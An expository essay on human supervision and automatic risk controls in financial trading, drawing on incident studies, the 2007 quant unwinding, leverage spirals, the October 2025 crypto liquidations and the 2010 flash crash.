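Trading firms rarely publish their mistakes, but for *Human factors in financial trading* (2016), Leaver and Reader collected 750 incident reports from an energy trading company between January 2013 and January 2015. Staff submitted the reports voluntarily and could remain anonymous. The incidents amounted to about 1% of the company's trades.

The researchers sorted the incidents by the human problems behind them, and an incident could have several. They found a slip or lapse, such as typing an extra digit, in 61% of incidents, poor situation awareness (losing track of what was happening or what would happen next) in 51%, and poor teamwork in 40%. The most common specific problem was poor attention, which appeared in 213 incidents.

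About 70% of the incidents were near misses, in which the company's controls caught the error. Slips alone were commonly caught, while poor situation awareness combined with poor teamwork most often led to a failure. This is plausible, because a colleague who checks a trade can see an extra zero but can't easily correct a misunderstanding they share. Staff on Citigroup's execution desk had a problem of this kind in 2022, when they failed to connect the market's fall with their own alerts.

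About 90% of the incidents involved more than one team. Many of the errors began with the traders, and other teams then either caught them or let them through. Firms might therefore learn more from drilling traders, risk staff and technology staff together than from training each group separately. A later study co-written by Reader, *Near misses in financial trading* (2018), also found that situation awareness and teamwork were important as a last line of defence against errors.

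These findings are limited as evidence about people who supervise algorithms because the reports come from one company and cover all sorts of trading errors. People can also report only what they notice, and they may be more willing to admit to a typing mistake than to a bad decision. Leaver and Reader found decision-making problems in only 3.6% of incidents, but they suggest that incident reports may be a poor way to study decisions. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that supervisors make good decisions about when to stop.

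### Half an hour to press the switch

*Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) provides better evidence about a decision to stop. Min and Borch, with colleagues, carried out 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020, mostly at firms that specialise in algorithmic trading. They also closely studied Tyler Capital, a London company with about 50 staff that trades futures with its own money. They interviewed 18 people there, visited three times and read internal incident reports.

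In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both undersea cables that connected Tyler to the US. The network company had laid the cables far apart so that one accident would not cut both. Tyler's trading program ran on a server next to the exchange's computers in Illinois, so it kept trading normally, but staff in London could no longer monitor it properly.

An automatic alert told staff they had lost their monitoring. The head of trading followed a prepared procedure, contacted the network company and the exchange, and switched to a slower monitoring tool supplied by the exchange. He decided this tool wasn't good enough and used the kill switch. The network came back about 12 hours later. Staff then checked the system, reconciled every order, and afterwards reviewed how well they had responded.

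Min and Borch report that algorithmic trading firms routinely use a kill switch after heavy losses. Tyler used its switch with no sign of a loss or a fault, because it would trade only while its staff could watch the program. This is a sound rule for a firm whose program might go wrong unseen. If several firms followed the same rule and depended on the same cables, a failure outside the market could make them all stop at once.

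Tyler's staff still took almost 30 minutes to press the switch. They had been alerted automatically, had a procedure and knew who was in charge, so they spent nearly all of that time assessing the problem and deciding what to do. At Knight's average rate, a faulty program would have built up about $4.4 billion of positions in 30 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, because Tyler's program was working, and Min and Borch think most firms would respond much faster to a critical failure. But nobody at Tyler could be sure the program would keep working while they couldn't monitor it properly.

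The researchers concluded that Tyler had probably gone further than most firms to make its operations reliable, and that even good human procedures need automatic controls as a backup. They acknowledged that firms have an interest in appearing reliable, and said they had checked what people told them against internal documents and their own observations.

In 2018 Tyler hired a law firm to simulate a much worse case, in which several of Tyler's strategies interacted badly and set off a market panic while its monitoring was defective. Tyler had to relax some of its controls to make the scenario possible. The lawyers judged the existing protections very strong, but Tyler still tightened some monitoring procedures afterwards. An exercise like this can test how people diagnose a problem and who has the authority to stop trading, which a test of the kill switch alone would miss.

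### Does a stop button improve the market?

Stopping an algorithm may protect the supervisor's own firm, but it does not necessarily improve prices. In an experiment by Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (*Humans in charge of trading robots*, 2024), 137 participants recruited at two Australian universities traded an artificial share in 17 sessions. In 13 of the sessions, they could also launch simple trading robots.

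The share paid a random dividend averaging 50 cents in each of 15 periods and was worthless at the end, so its true value started at $7.50 and fell by 50 cents a period. Markets of this kind reliably produce bubbles, in which people pay far more than the share is worth. A robot either posted offers at prices its owner had chosen or waited for someone else to post a good enough offer. The table shows the average gap between the trading price and the true value, in experimental dollars.

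| Sessions | Number | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Manual trading only | 4 | $1.79 |
| Robots that people could stop at any time | 7 | $1.72 |
| Robots that ran until the end of the period | 3 | $2.09 |
| As above, with a penalty for not using a robot | 3 | $1.61 |

None of the differences between these four groups was statistically significant. The researchers had expected robots to improve prices, especially when people had to commit to a robot, because they would then choose a strategy more carefully. They found neither effect, but with only three or four sessions in most groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

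When people could stop their robots, they averaged 9.4 stops and 11.2 launches per period. In the first of these sessions, they launched 35 robots in the opening period, although only five were active at any one time. Asparouhova and colleagues attribute that period's wild prices to people rapidly stopping and replacing robots. Giving everyone a stop button can therefore make a market less stable if many people use it while they are still working out what the others will do.

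Sudden crashes and surges were significantly more common than under manual trading only when there was a penalty for not using a robot. Judging from the published regression, the odds of a crash were about 65% lower when a trade involved an order that someone had entered by hand. People may have steadied the market, or they may have chosen to trade by hand at calmer moments.

The participants who did best financially launched robots but also kept trading by hand. This may reflect skill, since someone who knows when to use a robot may also be better at trading without one. The paper opens with contrary advice from the trader E. P. Chan, who has found that overriding a model is rarely a good idea, however dangerous the market looks.

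Both views could be partly right. *Trading robots and financial markets trading solutions*, a survey of experiments with people and robots, reports that people generally earn slightly less than robots, except in more unstable markets or against slower robots. Overriding a sound model may therefore be a mistake on most days and useful on a few, but a supervisor has to know which days those are.

None of this tests how well people supervise a broken program. The robots in the Australian experiment worked as programmed, and the participants were trading for themselves, with no risk department overseeing them. A closer test would secretly introduce faults into some of the robots and measure how long people took to stop the faulty ones and how often they stopped ones that were working properly.

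### Are people too slow?

The argument against relying on human supervisors is that they react too slowly. The fastest algorithms respond to changes in the order book in millionths of a second or less. Even if a supervisor had responded quickly and stopped Knight's router 30 seconds after the fault appeared, the firm would already have had about $74 million of unwanted positions, assuming they built up at the average rate. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another too quickly for people to intervene. Min and Borch think automated markets fit this description.

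This is a good reason not to make a person the only defence against a runaway loop. An automatic limit on the firm's own activity will nearly always be faster, and it doesn't depend on someone watching the right screen. But much of a supervisor's work has to happen before or after the few seconds in which a person is too slow.

Human supervisors set the limits. At Knight, people could have decided months earlier, without time pressure, to link the 33 Account's limit to an automatic block. A second technician could have found the missing code at any time in the days before 1 August. People can also learn from smaller failures, but Knight learned too little from one in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks accidentally used test data to produce real quotes. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from other systems.

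People also judge what caused a loss. An automatic limit can detect that a program has lost $50,000, but the cause may be a bug, a bad price or real news, and each needs a different response. Knight's staff got this judgement badly wrong under pressure. People should probably make such judgements after an automatic stop, when a mistake loses less money and they have time to check it.

People also have to authorise restarts, but speed matters little here because ten more minutes of checking usually costs far less than repeating the fault. It therefore makes sense for a firm to let many people stop an algorithm but only a few restart it. Supervisors must also know that they won't be punished for a reasonable false alarm. The cost of stopping a sound program is visible and easy to blame on someone, whereas the loss that an early stop prevented never appears in the accounts. A cautious supervisor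 who isn't protected from that blame may keep looking for proof while the loss grows.

This arrangement is less suitable for a market maker whose programs are sound but have paused because prices moved sharply. If stopping is automatic and restarting needs a person, many firms may leave the market within a second and take minutes to return. During the flash crash of 2010, people at these firms had to judge whether it was safe to resume trading. A market maker could shorten the delay by deciding in advance which checks its staff must make after a price-based pause, and by letting them restart with small quotes once they have confirmed its data and positions. It could then reserve the full investigation for stops that suggest a fault in its own programs.

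## Losses from selling to get back under a limit

A limit on new orders can stop a fund from buying more but never forces it to sell. Other limits require liquidation, which means selling positions (or buying back short ones) to reduce exposure. A fund can breach such a limit without trading if prices fall. It then has to sell into the falling market, and its sales may push the price down further and add to the loss the limit was meant to cap.

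### Stop-losses, leverage caps and margin calls

A stop-loss order is a stop order meant to limit the loss on a holding. Someone who owns 10,000 shares at $50 and sets the trigger at $48 may expect to lose no more than $20,000. But if buyers are scarce and the shares sell for $46 on average, the loss is $40,000. When many holders choose triggers near $48, their orders go out together and help make buyers scarce.

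A leverage cap limits a fund's assets to a multiple of its equity (its assets minus its debts). Falling prices reduce assets and equity by the same amount, but that amount is a larger share of equity, so leverage rises.

A lender imposes a similar cap through margin, the part of a security's price that the trader has to pay with their own money. A margin of 12.5% allows leverage of up to 8. If losses use up the margin, the lender demands more money, which is known as a margin call, and can usually sell the position if the trader doesn't pay. Only the lender can waive a margin call, so a fund's managers can't set it aside as they could a leverage cap of their own.

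Lenders can also raise the margin, often at the worst time. Brunnermeier and Pedersen report in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* that in the October 1987 crash one bank raised its margin from 25% to 30% for all specialists, the market makers of the New York Stock Exchange. Thirteen specialist firms had no buying power left by the end of 19 October.

### How a 1% fall becomes a 2% fall

A fund with equity of 100 and assets of 800 is at its leverage cap of 8. If prices fall 1%, it loses 8, leaving equity of 92 and assets of 792. The cap now allows assets of only 8 × 92 = 736, so the fund has to sell 56.

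This example assumes that each unit sold lowers the price by 0.01%, the fund gets the price from just before each of its sales, and nobody else steps in to buy. Selling 56 units lowers the price by 0.56%, which puts the fund over its cap again.

| Round | Price fall | Equity | Assets before selling | Sale needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 92.0 | 792 | 56 |
| 2 | 0.56% | 87.9 | 732 | 29 |
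| 3 | 0.29% | 85.9 | 701 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.14% | 84.9 | 686 | 7 |
| After all rounds | 2.1% in total | 84.0 | 672 | 112 in total |

The cap doubles the fund's loss from 8 to 16. A limit that only blocked new purchases would have left the fund with equity of 92 and leverage of 8.6.

Each sale is roughly half the size of the one before. The ratio between them is

next sale ÷ this sale = (leverage cap − 1) × price fall per unit sold × assets still held

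In the first round this ratio is 7 × 0.0001 × 736, or about 0.52. The sales die out when the ratio is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. Higher leverage, a thinner market and a bigger fund all raise the ratio. It falls as the fund sells and its assets shrink, so even growing sales eventually start to shrink, unless the fund runs out of equity first.

Similar funds raise the ratio too, because each fund's sales lower the price of what the others hold. Two identical funds have the same effect as one fund in a market where each sale moves the price twice as far. The table shows the same calculation for several identical funds, all starting with the same 1% fall.

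| Identical funds | First sale by each | Second sale by each | Equity left in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 29 | 84 |
| 2 | 56 | 58 | 54 |
| 3 | 56 | 87 | 20 |
| 4 | 56 | 115 | 4 |
| 5 | 56 | 144 | None |

All these funds have the same leverage, follow the same rule and suffer the same initial loss. A manager who tested the cap on one fund alone would conclude that the fund could survive a 1% fall, but that would be badly wrong if four similar funds were in the market.

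Funds may also sell when no limit requires it. Pedersen (2009), in *When Everyone Runs for the Exit*, gives an example with two traders who each own eight shares priced at $116. Each share sold lowers the price by $1. If one trader has to sell everything and the other does nothing, the seller gets an average of $112 a share. If the other trader expects this and sells too, the price falls to $100 and both get an average of only $108. The second trader then buys back at an average of $104, making $4 a share at the first trader's expense. This works only when few outsiders have money ready to buy. If enough do, they compete for the shares and the price doesn't overshoot.

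### Brunnermeier and Pedersen's liquidity spirals

The worked example is a simple case of what Brunnermeier and Pedersen call a loss spiral. In their model, speculators make markets liquid by buying from customers who need to sell, which requires capital. When a shock reduces their capital, they buy less or sell. Prices then fall, and the losses on what they still hold reduce their capital again. The total effect is the sum of an infinite series with one term for each round of losses, like the shrinking sales in the first table.

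In a margin spiral, falling prices also lead lenders to demand more margin. If the lender in the example raised its margin from 12.5% to 15% after the first 1% fall, the fund's equity of 92 would support assets of only 613, and the fund would have to sell 179 instead of 56.

The two spirals together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. If losses alone or margins alone give each round 0.3 times the force of the previous one, the total effect is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 times the original shock. With both, each round has 0.6 times the force of the previous one, and the total is 2.5 times the shock.

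Whether margins rise depends on what lenders know about why prices fell. A lender who knows that the only cause is a temporary shortage of buyers could safely ask for less margin, since the price is likely to recover. But lenders often can't tell a shortage of buyers from bad news, so they see volatile prices, expect more volatility and ask for more margin. The theory therefore predicts spirals when traders are close to their limits and lenders can't tell why prices are moving, rather than after every fall.

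Brunnermeier and Pedersen conclude that speculators should keep a safety buffer. If the fund in the example held assets of 600 instead of 800, prices could fall by about 4.8% before it reached its cap.

### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many quantitative equity funds suffered record losses while the overall stock market was fairly calm. These funds used computer models to buy some stocks and short others in similar amounts, so that broad market moves would cancel out. When a large fund unwinds its positions, it sells the stocks it owns and buys back those it has shorted, and any fund with similar positions loses on both sides.

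Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) simulates a simple strategy that buys the previous day's losers among US stocks and shorts the winners. It assumes leverage of 8 to 1, counting both long and short positions, so a fund with $100 of capital would own $400 of stocks and short another $400.

The simulated fund lost 4.64% on Tuesday 7 August, 11.33% on Wednesday and 11.43% on Thursday, then gained 23.67% on Friday. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a fall in the overall market can't explain the losses on those days. Friday's rebound suggests that heavy selling, rather than a lasting change in the stocks' value, had moved prices.

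Khandani and Lo hypothesize that one or more large funds or bank trading desks unwound their positions quickly, perhaps to meet margin calls on mortgage investments. Other funds with similar positions lost money and cut their own risk before Thursday's open, which Khandani and Lo call "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

In a second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) examined records of individual trades. They found signs that funds began unwinding positions in July and that market makers withdrew capital from 8 August. Sellers therefore faced fewer buyers just as more funds began to sell. Pedersen reports estimates from prime brokers, which lend to hedge funds, that quantitative funds cut their positions by about half. He also found that a typical strategy lost money in 90% of the ten-minute intervals on Tuesday, a pattern that persistent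 selling explains much better than chance.

One small manager's account is consistent with this. Kane and Enos (2008), in *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity*, report that their portfolio fell 4% on each of 8 and 9 August. They argue that a 10% cut, modest for any one fund, was enough to cause severe losses at every fund when all of them made it. Diversification also failed, as the correlation between their returns and those of a simulated short-term strategy rose from 18% earlier in the year to 84% in August.

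All this evidence is indirect. Khandani and Lo stress that they can't tell whether the first seller had to sell or chose to, and their simulation is much cruder than a real fund. But several methods point to the same explanation, and the conclusion that funds made the losses worse by cutting positions at the same time doesn't depend on knowing who sold first.

### Did the managers who held on do better?

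In the simulation, a fund that kept the same amount invested all week lost only 1.72%. A fund that adjusted its positions every morning to keep its leverage at 8 to 1 would have lost about 5.5%, because it would have had less invested on Friday. One that halved its positions before Thursday's open would have lost about 7.8%. These figures ignore the cost of selling, so they understate the losses of the funds that cut their positions.

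But a fund that kept all its positions would have had leverage of nearly 11 to 1 by Thursday's close, and it would have needed a lender willing to accept that. Many managers may have had no choice but to sell.

The results of real funds are harder to read. The table uses figures from de Sa'Pinto (2007), a reporter for HedgeWorld.

| Fund | Response | Return in early August | Return by late August |
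|---|---|---|---|
| AQR Global Stock Selection High Volatility | Most investors stayed | −12.5% | −3.5% |
| Renaissance Institutional Equities | Kept to its system | −8.7% | Close to zero or positive |
| Highbridge Statistical Market Neutral | Investors withdrew about $350 million | −7.2% | −2.7% |
| Man AHL Diversified | Managers reduced positions | −6.9% | −2.8% |

AQR's fund recovered 72% of its loss and Man AHL's recovered 59%, a small gap for such different funds. Man AHL followed trends in futures and currencies, so it wasn't in the same crowded trade. De Sa'Pinto doesn't say how much AQR sold during the worst days. The investors who left Highbridge around 10 August did worse than those who stayed because they missed the rebound.

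Goldman Sachs and some outside investors put $3 billion into Goldman's Global Equity Opportunities fund, which had lost about 30% that year. Goldman called this an attempt to exploit an opportunity. Buying after such a fall was probably sensible, but a retrospective quoted by Climateer Investing (2017) reports that Goldman eventually closed the fund. It reports that Tykhe Capital, whose funds had lost between 17% and 31% by 9 August, also shut down.

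The managers who did well had correctly judged the cause of their losses. Clifford Asness, AQR's founder, told investors that the strategy had become too crowded, not that the models had failed, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Another Hedge Fund Reports Trouble* (2007). Clues at the time included large losses without news and losses on both sides of the portfolio. However, a manager whose model had stopped working would have been tempted to give the same explanation.

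### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Managers had days to decide whether to sell in August 2007, but on 10 October 2025 cryptocurrency exchanges closed many traders' positions before the traders could react.

Most of these positions were perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of a coin and never expire. Traders post collateral and can take positions many times its size, up to 125 times on some exchanges. At that leverage, a fall of 0.8% wipes out the collateral.

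Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, illustrates liquidation with a trader who posts $1,000 of collateral to buy $10,000 of exposure. The exchange starts to liquidate when the price has fallen by 9%, while $100 of collateral remains. If prices are falling so fast that the exchange can only sell at 12% below the starting price, the loss is $1,200, which is $200 more than the collateral. An insurance fund normally covers the shortfall.

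When the insurance fund isn't enough, the exchange closes the positions of traders who are winning, which is called automatic deleveraging. Most exchanges rank these traders by profit and leverage and start at the top. The exchange can close a losing long position against a winning short one without finding a buyer in the order book, which avoids another forced sale at a lower price. But a trader who owns Bitcoin and has shorted futures as a hedge could lose the hedge while the price of Bitcoin is still falling.

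The selling began after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained* puts the forced closures at more than $19 billion across about 1.6 million accounts, including $6.9 billion in 40 minutes. Independent Reserve, an Australian crypto exchange, says the true total may be higher. On the Hyperliquid exchange, automatic deleveraging closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, by Chitra's count. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) gives a similar figure, $2.047 billion for the day.

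Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took between $45 million and $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. He works for Gauntlet, a company that models risk for crypto businesses, but his method and Hyperliquid's records are public. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that outsiders can't check Binance, a larger exchange, in the same way. Binance has also stopped publishing data on individual liquidations, so *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) had to infer their effects from other trading data.

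It is therefore hard to tell how much of the fall the liquidations caused. Bitcoin fell about 14.5% to roughly $104,800, then ended the week at about $115,300. One would expect a rebound after forced selling, as in August 2007. But Trump also appeared to withdraw his threat, which may also have helped the price recover.

Traders could do little once the liquidations started. They could add collateral or close positions early, but FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* reports that frozen exchange interfaces prevented some traders from managing their risk or moving money between exchanges. Many had also pooled their collateral, so a loss on one coin could trigger sales of others. Borrowing less or keeping collateral separate would have helped, but traders had to do this beforehand. One exchange later credited its users with more than $328 million.

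Traditional clearing houses can also make winners share the losses when a member defaults, but Chitra notes that their staff usually carry out the process by hand and that members can settle disputes in court. Reverre, writing for the exchange group LSEG, argues that forced liquidation adds stress at the wrong time. LSEG has an interest in this view because it sells clearing services, but the spiral arithmetic supports it. A slower process is also dangerous, because someone has to bear the growing loss while people deliberate.

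### Cutting and adding in 2025 and 2026

Quantitative funds have since had several smaller episodes like the one in August 2007. The closest parallel was in early October 2025, when systematic funds lost about 1.8% over four trading days as they rushed to sell the same positions, according to Finance News Network's *Systematic Hedge Funds Face October Losses*. US share indexes were at record highs at the time. Earlier that year, a strategy of buying recent winners and shorting recent losers fell 21% in four weeks, and some of the largest hedge funds had to unwind crowded trades, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Hedge-fund momentum bets crater all at once in volatile markets* (2025).

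Some managers have responded by cutting positions, and others by adding capital. During a sell-off of artificial intelligence stocks in the summer of 2026, stock-picking funds left their AI trades so quickly that hedge fund leverage fell to its lowest in a year, according to CNA's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (2026). In China, where one quantitative fund at High-Flyer lost 15.7% in a week, several other managers put their own money into their funds. The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder’s fund slumps 16% as AI rout hits China quants* (2026) reports that one of them, Lingjun, pledged 200 million yuan. This may also persuade investors to stay, but 200 million yuan is small for an industry in which High-Flyer alone manages more than 70 billion.

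CNA's *Tech selloff wipes out hedge fund gains, prompting risk cuts and layoffs* (2026) reports that funds that had cut their positions before the US midterm elections in November 2026 bought again during a one-day rally, then lost money when technology stocks plunged the next day. It also reports that several large funds had reduced leverage and laid off teams that were losing money. Millennium, a $95 billion hedge fund, was withdrawing more than $1.5 billion from two outside funds after they lost money, according to cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026). Nobody has published what these firms would have earned had they not cut back, so it is unclear which response was best.

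### Cutting by rule or by judgement

Khandani and Lo's simulation can also show the choice a manager faced on Wednesday evening, after two bad days and without knowing what would happen on Friday. The table shows how much of an initial 100 would remain after Friday's actual rebound, and how much would remain if Friday had instead been another loss like Thursday's.

| Choice before Thursday's open | Friday rebounds | Friday repeats Thursday |
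|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 98 | 63 |
| Sell half | 92 | 75 |
| Sell everything | 86 | 86 |

On average, keeping everything pays only if the chance of a rebound is above about 65%. That is a demanding standard for someone who has just lost 14% and doesn't know why. If investors or lenders would close the fund once it fell to 70, the manager should want even better odds, because a closed fund can't benefit from a later recovery.

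The best argument for a rule is that it makes the fund cut its positions while it still has enough capital to survive, even if the manager is sure that prices will recover. Managers who are losing money have strong incentives to believe that, including their pay and reputation. A rule set in a calm month commits them before they have those incentives.

The argument for judgement is that a rule triggers sales regardless of why the price fell, even when the only cause is other funds selling, which is when selling costs most. A rule that other traders can guess is worse, because they can sell first and buy back at a lower price, as in Pedersen's example. But judgement helps only if the manager can identify the cause more reliably than a rule could and has a lender who will wait.

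A fund can set by rule how much to sell and let a person decide how fast. That person should not share in the trader's profits, and should have a deadline so that a slow sale doesn't become a refusal to sell. The fund could also start selling well before it reaches its lender's limit. Small early sales move the price less, and they leave the fund room to stop if the fall looks temporary.

Starting early requires a buffer, and competition makes a buffer expensive to keep. Khandani and Lo found that their strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007, so a fund needed leverage of almost 9 to 1 to earn what it had once earned at 2 to 1. If all funds agreed to borrow less, each would be safer, but any fund that broke the agreement would earn more than the rest and still benefit from the calmer market that their lower borrowing created.

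## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, many firms in the US stock market stopped trading, which sounds much safer than the simultaneous selling that deepened quantitative funds' losses in August 2007. Prices had been falling all day on bad news about European government debt. Shortly after 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, they dropped by more than 5% in about five minutes, and some well-known shares briefly traded for a penny. By 3:08, most prices were roughly back to their levels before the drop.

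The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated the crash together. Their staffs released preliminary findings on 18 May and final findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), is the best evidence on why firms stopped trading, because the staffs interviewed more than three dozen of them.

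### A sale with no price limit

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day. It trades only on an exchange run by CME Group in Chicago. The hedge was not reckless in itself. It would have offset only about 5% of the seller's portfolio, which CME Group (2010) put at $75 billion.

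The company had sold as many contracts in a day before, but it had used a mixture of manual orders and algorithms that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 had taken more than five hours to sell. This time a single algorithm sold 75,000 in about 20 minutes. The CFTC and SEC staffs describe the choice between a broker, manual orders and an algorithm as a choice about how much human judgement to involve, and the company had chosen to involve very little.

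The algorithm was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It would aim to sell 1,800 contracts after a minute in which the market traded 20,000, and 9,000 after a minute in which it traded 100,000. This is usually a reasonable way to avoid swamping a market, because a busy market tends to have plenty of buyers.

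The rule of selling contracts equal to 9% of trading volume works badly when repeated trading of the same contracts drives up volume. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and rarely hold much for long. In about 15 seconds just before the low, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The rule would require selling another 2,430 contracts in response to that volume, even though hardly any of it came from buyers who wanted to keep what they bought.

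A supervisor who compared the algorithm with its instruction would have found nothing wrong, since it was selling the right contract at the specified percentage of trading volume. Futures prices fell by about 3% between 2:41 and the end of 2:44, so a price limit that paused the algorithm after a 2% fall would probably have stopped the selling before the worst moment. The pause would also have left the company partly unhedged in a falling market, which is presumably why a seller might prefer not to set such a limit.

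The danger was also hard to see. According to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, all the unfilled orders to buy E-minis totalled about 100,000 contracts in the morning, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 at 2:40, then fell to about 1,000 over the next four minutes or so. But depth within about 0.1% of the current price stayed stable for most of the afternoon, and the spread stayed narrow even while prices were falling fast. CME published only the orders at the ten price levels nearest the last trade on each side, which covered about 0.2% of the price. Most of the missing orders were further away, where traders couldn't see them.

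| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The company's algorithm starts selling |
| 2:40:00 | Orders to buy E-minis are down to 15,000 contracts |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini reaches its low of 1056, and CME pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes at 1056.75 |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture's shares trade at $0.01 |
| About 2:48:30 | The E-mini is back at 1097 |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes |

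### Five seconds without trading

In *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), CME's chief executive described the last moments of the fall almost trade by trade. One second before the pause, the E-mini was trading just under 1070. Several sellers pushed it down to 1062, which triggered a stop order to sell 150 contracts. That sale took the price to 1060.25 and triggered more stop orders, which took it to 1059. Another stop order for 150 contracts then took it to 1056, which would have triggered still more stop orders.

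The last six points of this fall happened in five thousandths of a second, on trades of about 400 contracts worth roughly $21 million. On a normal day, that amount would be trivial in the world's most heavily traded share-index future. The spread, usually a quarter of a point, momentarily widened to 6.5 points.

At that moment an automatic control called Stop Logic paused trading in the E-mini. It acts when a chain of stop orders would move the price more than a set distance, which was six points for the E-mini. For the next five seconds, firms could change or cancel orders and enter new ones other than market orders, but nothing could trade. CME then reopened the E-mini with an auction, as it does at the start of each day, and returned to normal trading. The price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

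The company's algorithm kept selling through the recovery. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in less than six minutes afterwards, at more than 7,000 a minute, while the price was rising. So a market with enough buyers could absorb this selling at well over twice the rate that had apparently helped cause the crash.

### Shares at a penny

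Many shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Procter & Gamble, the household-goods company, hit its low at 2:47:15. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, almost two and a half minutes after the low in the futures. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

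The penny trades came from stub quotes. Market makers could meet their duty to quote by offering to buy at a cent, a price they never expected anyone to accept. Once the serious buy orders were gone, market orders to sell traded against these quotes. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) estimate that about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 were short sales, so ordinary investors selling their own shares in a panic can't explain most of those trades.

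The extreme prices affected a minority of securities. About 86% never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price. Of those that fell by 60% or more, about 70% were exchange-traded funds, baskets of investments that trade like a single share.

Procter & Gamble's fall is in some ways stranger than the penny trades, because it was slower. The shares were down 23% for the day, and a minute later they reached their low, down 36%. Berman estimated that $25 million of buying at the earlier price would have been enough to prevent the further drop, but nobody in the market provided it. From that low, the shares rose by more than 25% in five minutes.

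A firm that had bought $1 million of the shares when they were down 23% would have lost about $170,000 within a minute, but five minutes later it would have been about $40,000 ahead. If the firm had an intraday loss limit of $100,000 that only blocked new orders, it would have kept its shares and still made the profit. A limit that required liquidation would have made it sell near the bottom.

### Why firms stopped

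In interviews with the SEC that began in June, firms said they had withdrawn because prices were moving too fast and because they were reaching their limits on positions, risk, losses and system capacity. They also doubted their data. Berman had expected to hear mostly about quirks in the exchanges' rules.

Many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices moved beyond a preset threshold, so that traders and risk managers could assess the market before resuming. According to the CFTC and SEC staffs, they then had to judge whether the prices were real, how close the firm was to its limits, how much it had already lost, and whether its computers could handle the volume. Because so many kinds of securities were falling at once, some also feared a catastrophe that they hadn't yet heard about.

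Checking the data would not necessarily have brought back the firms that had stopped trading. Firms told Berman that they couldn't trade if the prices were false, and might not want to even if the prices were true. Public price feeds were late that day, but most of the firms that supplied liquidity used faster feeds direct from the exchanges, so they had fairly good data even though they found the prices hard to believe.

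Supervisors also worried that exchanges might cancel some of their trades and not others. Suppose a share was at $40 at 2:40, and a market maker bought 10,000 at $12 and sold them at $20 a minute later. It would appear to have made $80,000. But the exchanges cancelled trades at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, which here means $16 or less. That would cancel the purchase but not the sale, so the firm would have to buy 10,000 shares at the current price of $40 to cover those it had sold at $20, and would lose $200,000.

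Buying was risky at the prices where buyers were most needed, because a firm couldn't know at 2:47 which trades the exchanges would later cancel. It therefore couldn't be sure what position it held.

Some firms responded by quoting wider spreads or smaller amounts, and a significant number left the market altogether. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Some firms that normally fill small investors' orders from their own holdings sent those orders to the exchanges instead, which added to the selling there.

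The staffs examined 12 large high-frequency firms in the share market and found that six scaled back after the broad market hit its low. Two of these largely stopped trading at about 2:47 p.m. for the rest of the day, and four cut back for between one and 21 minutes. The other six kept trading, but continued trading didn't always support prices. Berman found that about half of high-frequency firms' trades that day took orders that others had posted instead of supplying orders for others to trade against.

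The firms interviewed had an incentive to describe their withdrawal from the market as prudent. But their accounts are consistent with one another and with the collapse in market depth, and these firms were on the other side of many of the absurd trades.

### Getting back in

Most market makers' systems could pause automatically but needed a person to restart them. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that restarting took anywhere from seconds to hours.

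The range is wide because a restart could take very different amounts of work. A trader who only needed to check one price against a second source could do it in seconds. A firm that had hit a loss limit might need a senior manager's permission. A firm worried about cancelled trades might have had to wait for the exchanges' decision before it could calculate its position. Someone who feared an unknown catastrophe could hardly rule one out within a few minutes.

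Supervisors also had little financial reason to resume trading quickly. Suppose a market maker normally earns $39,000 a day, or $100 for each of the 390 minutes the market is open. Staying out for 20 minutes costs it $2,000. If going back in carries a 2% chance of losing $170,000, a loss the buyer of Procter & Gamble would have had for a minute, the expected loss is $3,400, so the firm does better to stay out.

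This calculation leaves out the large profits available to anyone who bought near the bottom and held on. A firm that was confident in its prices and expected its trades to stand would have counted those profits and might have returned to the market, but few firms were that confident.

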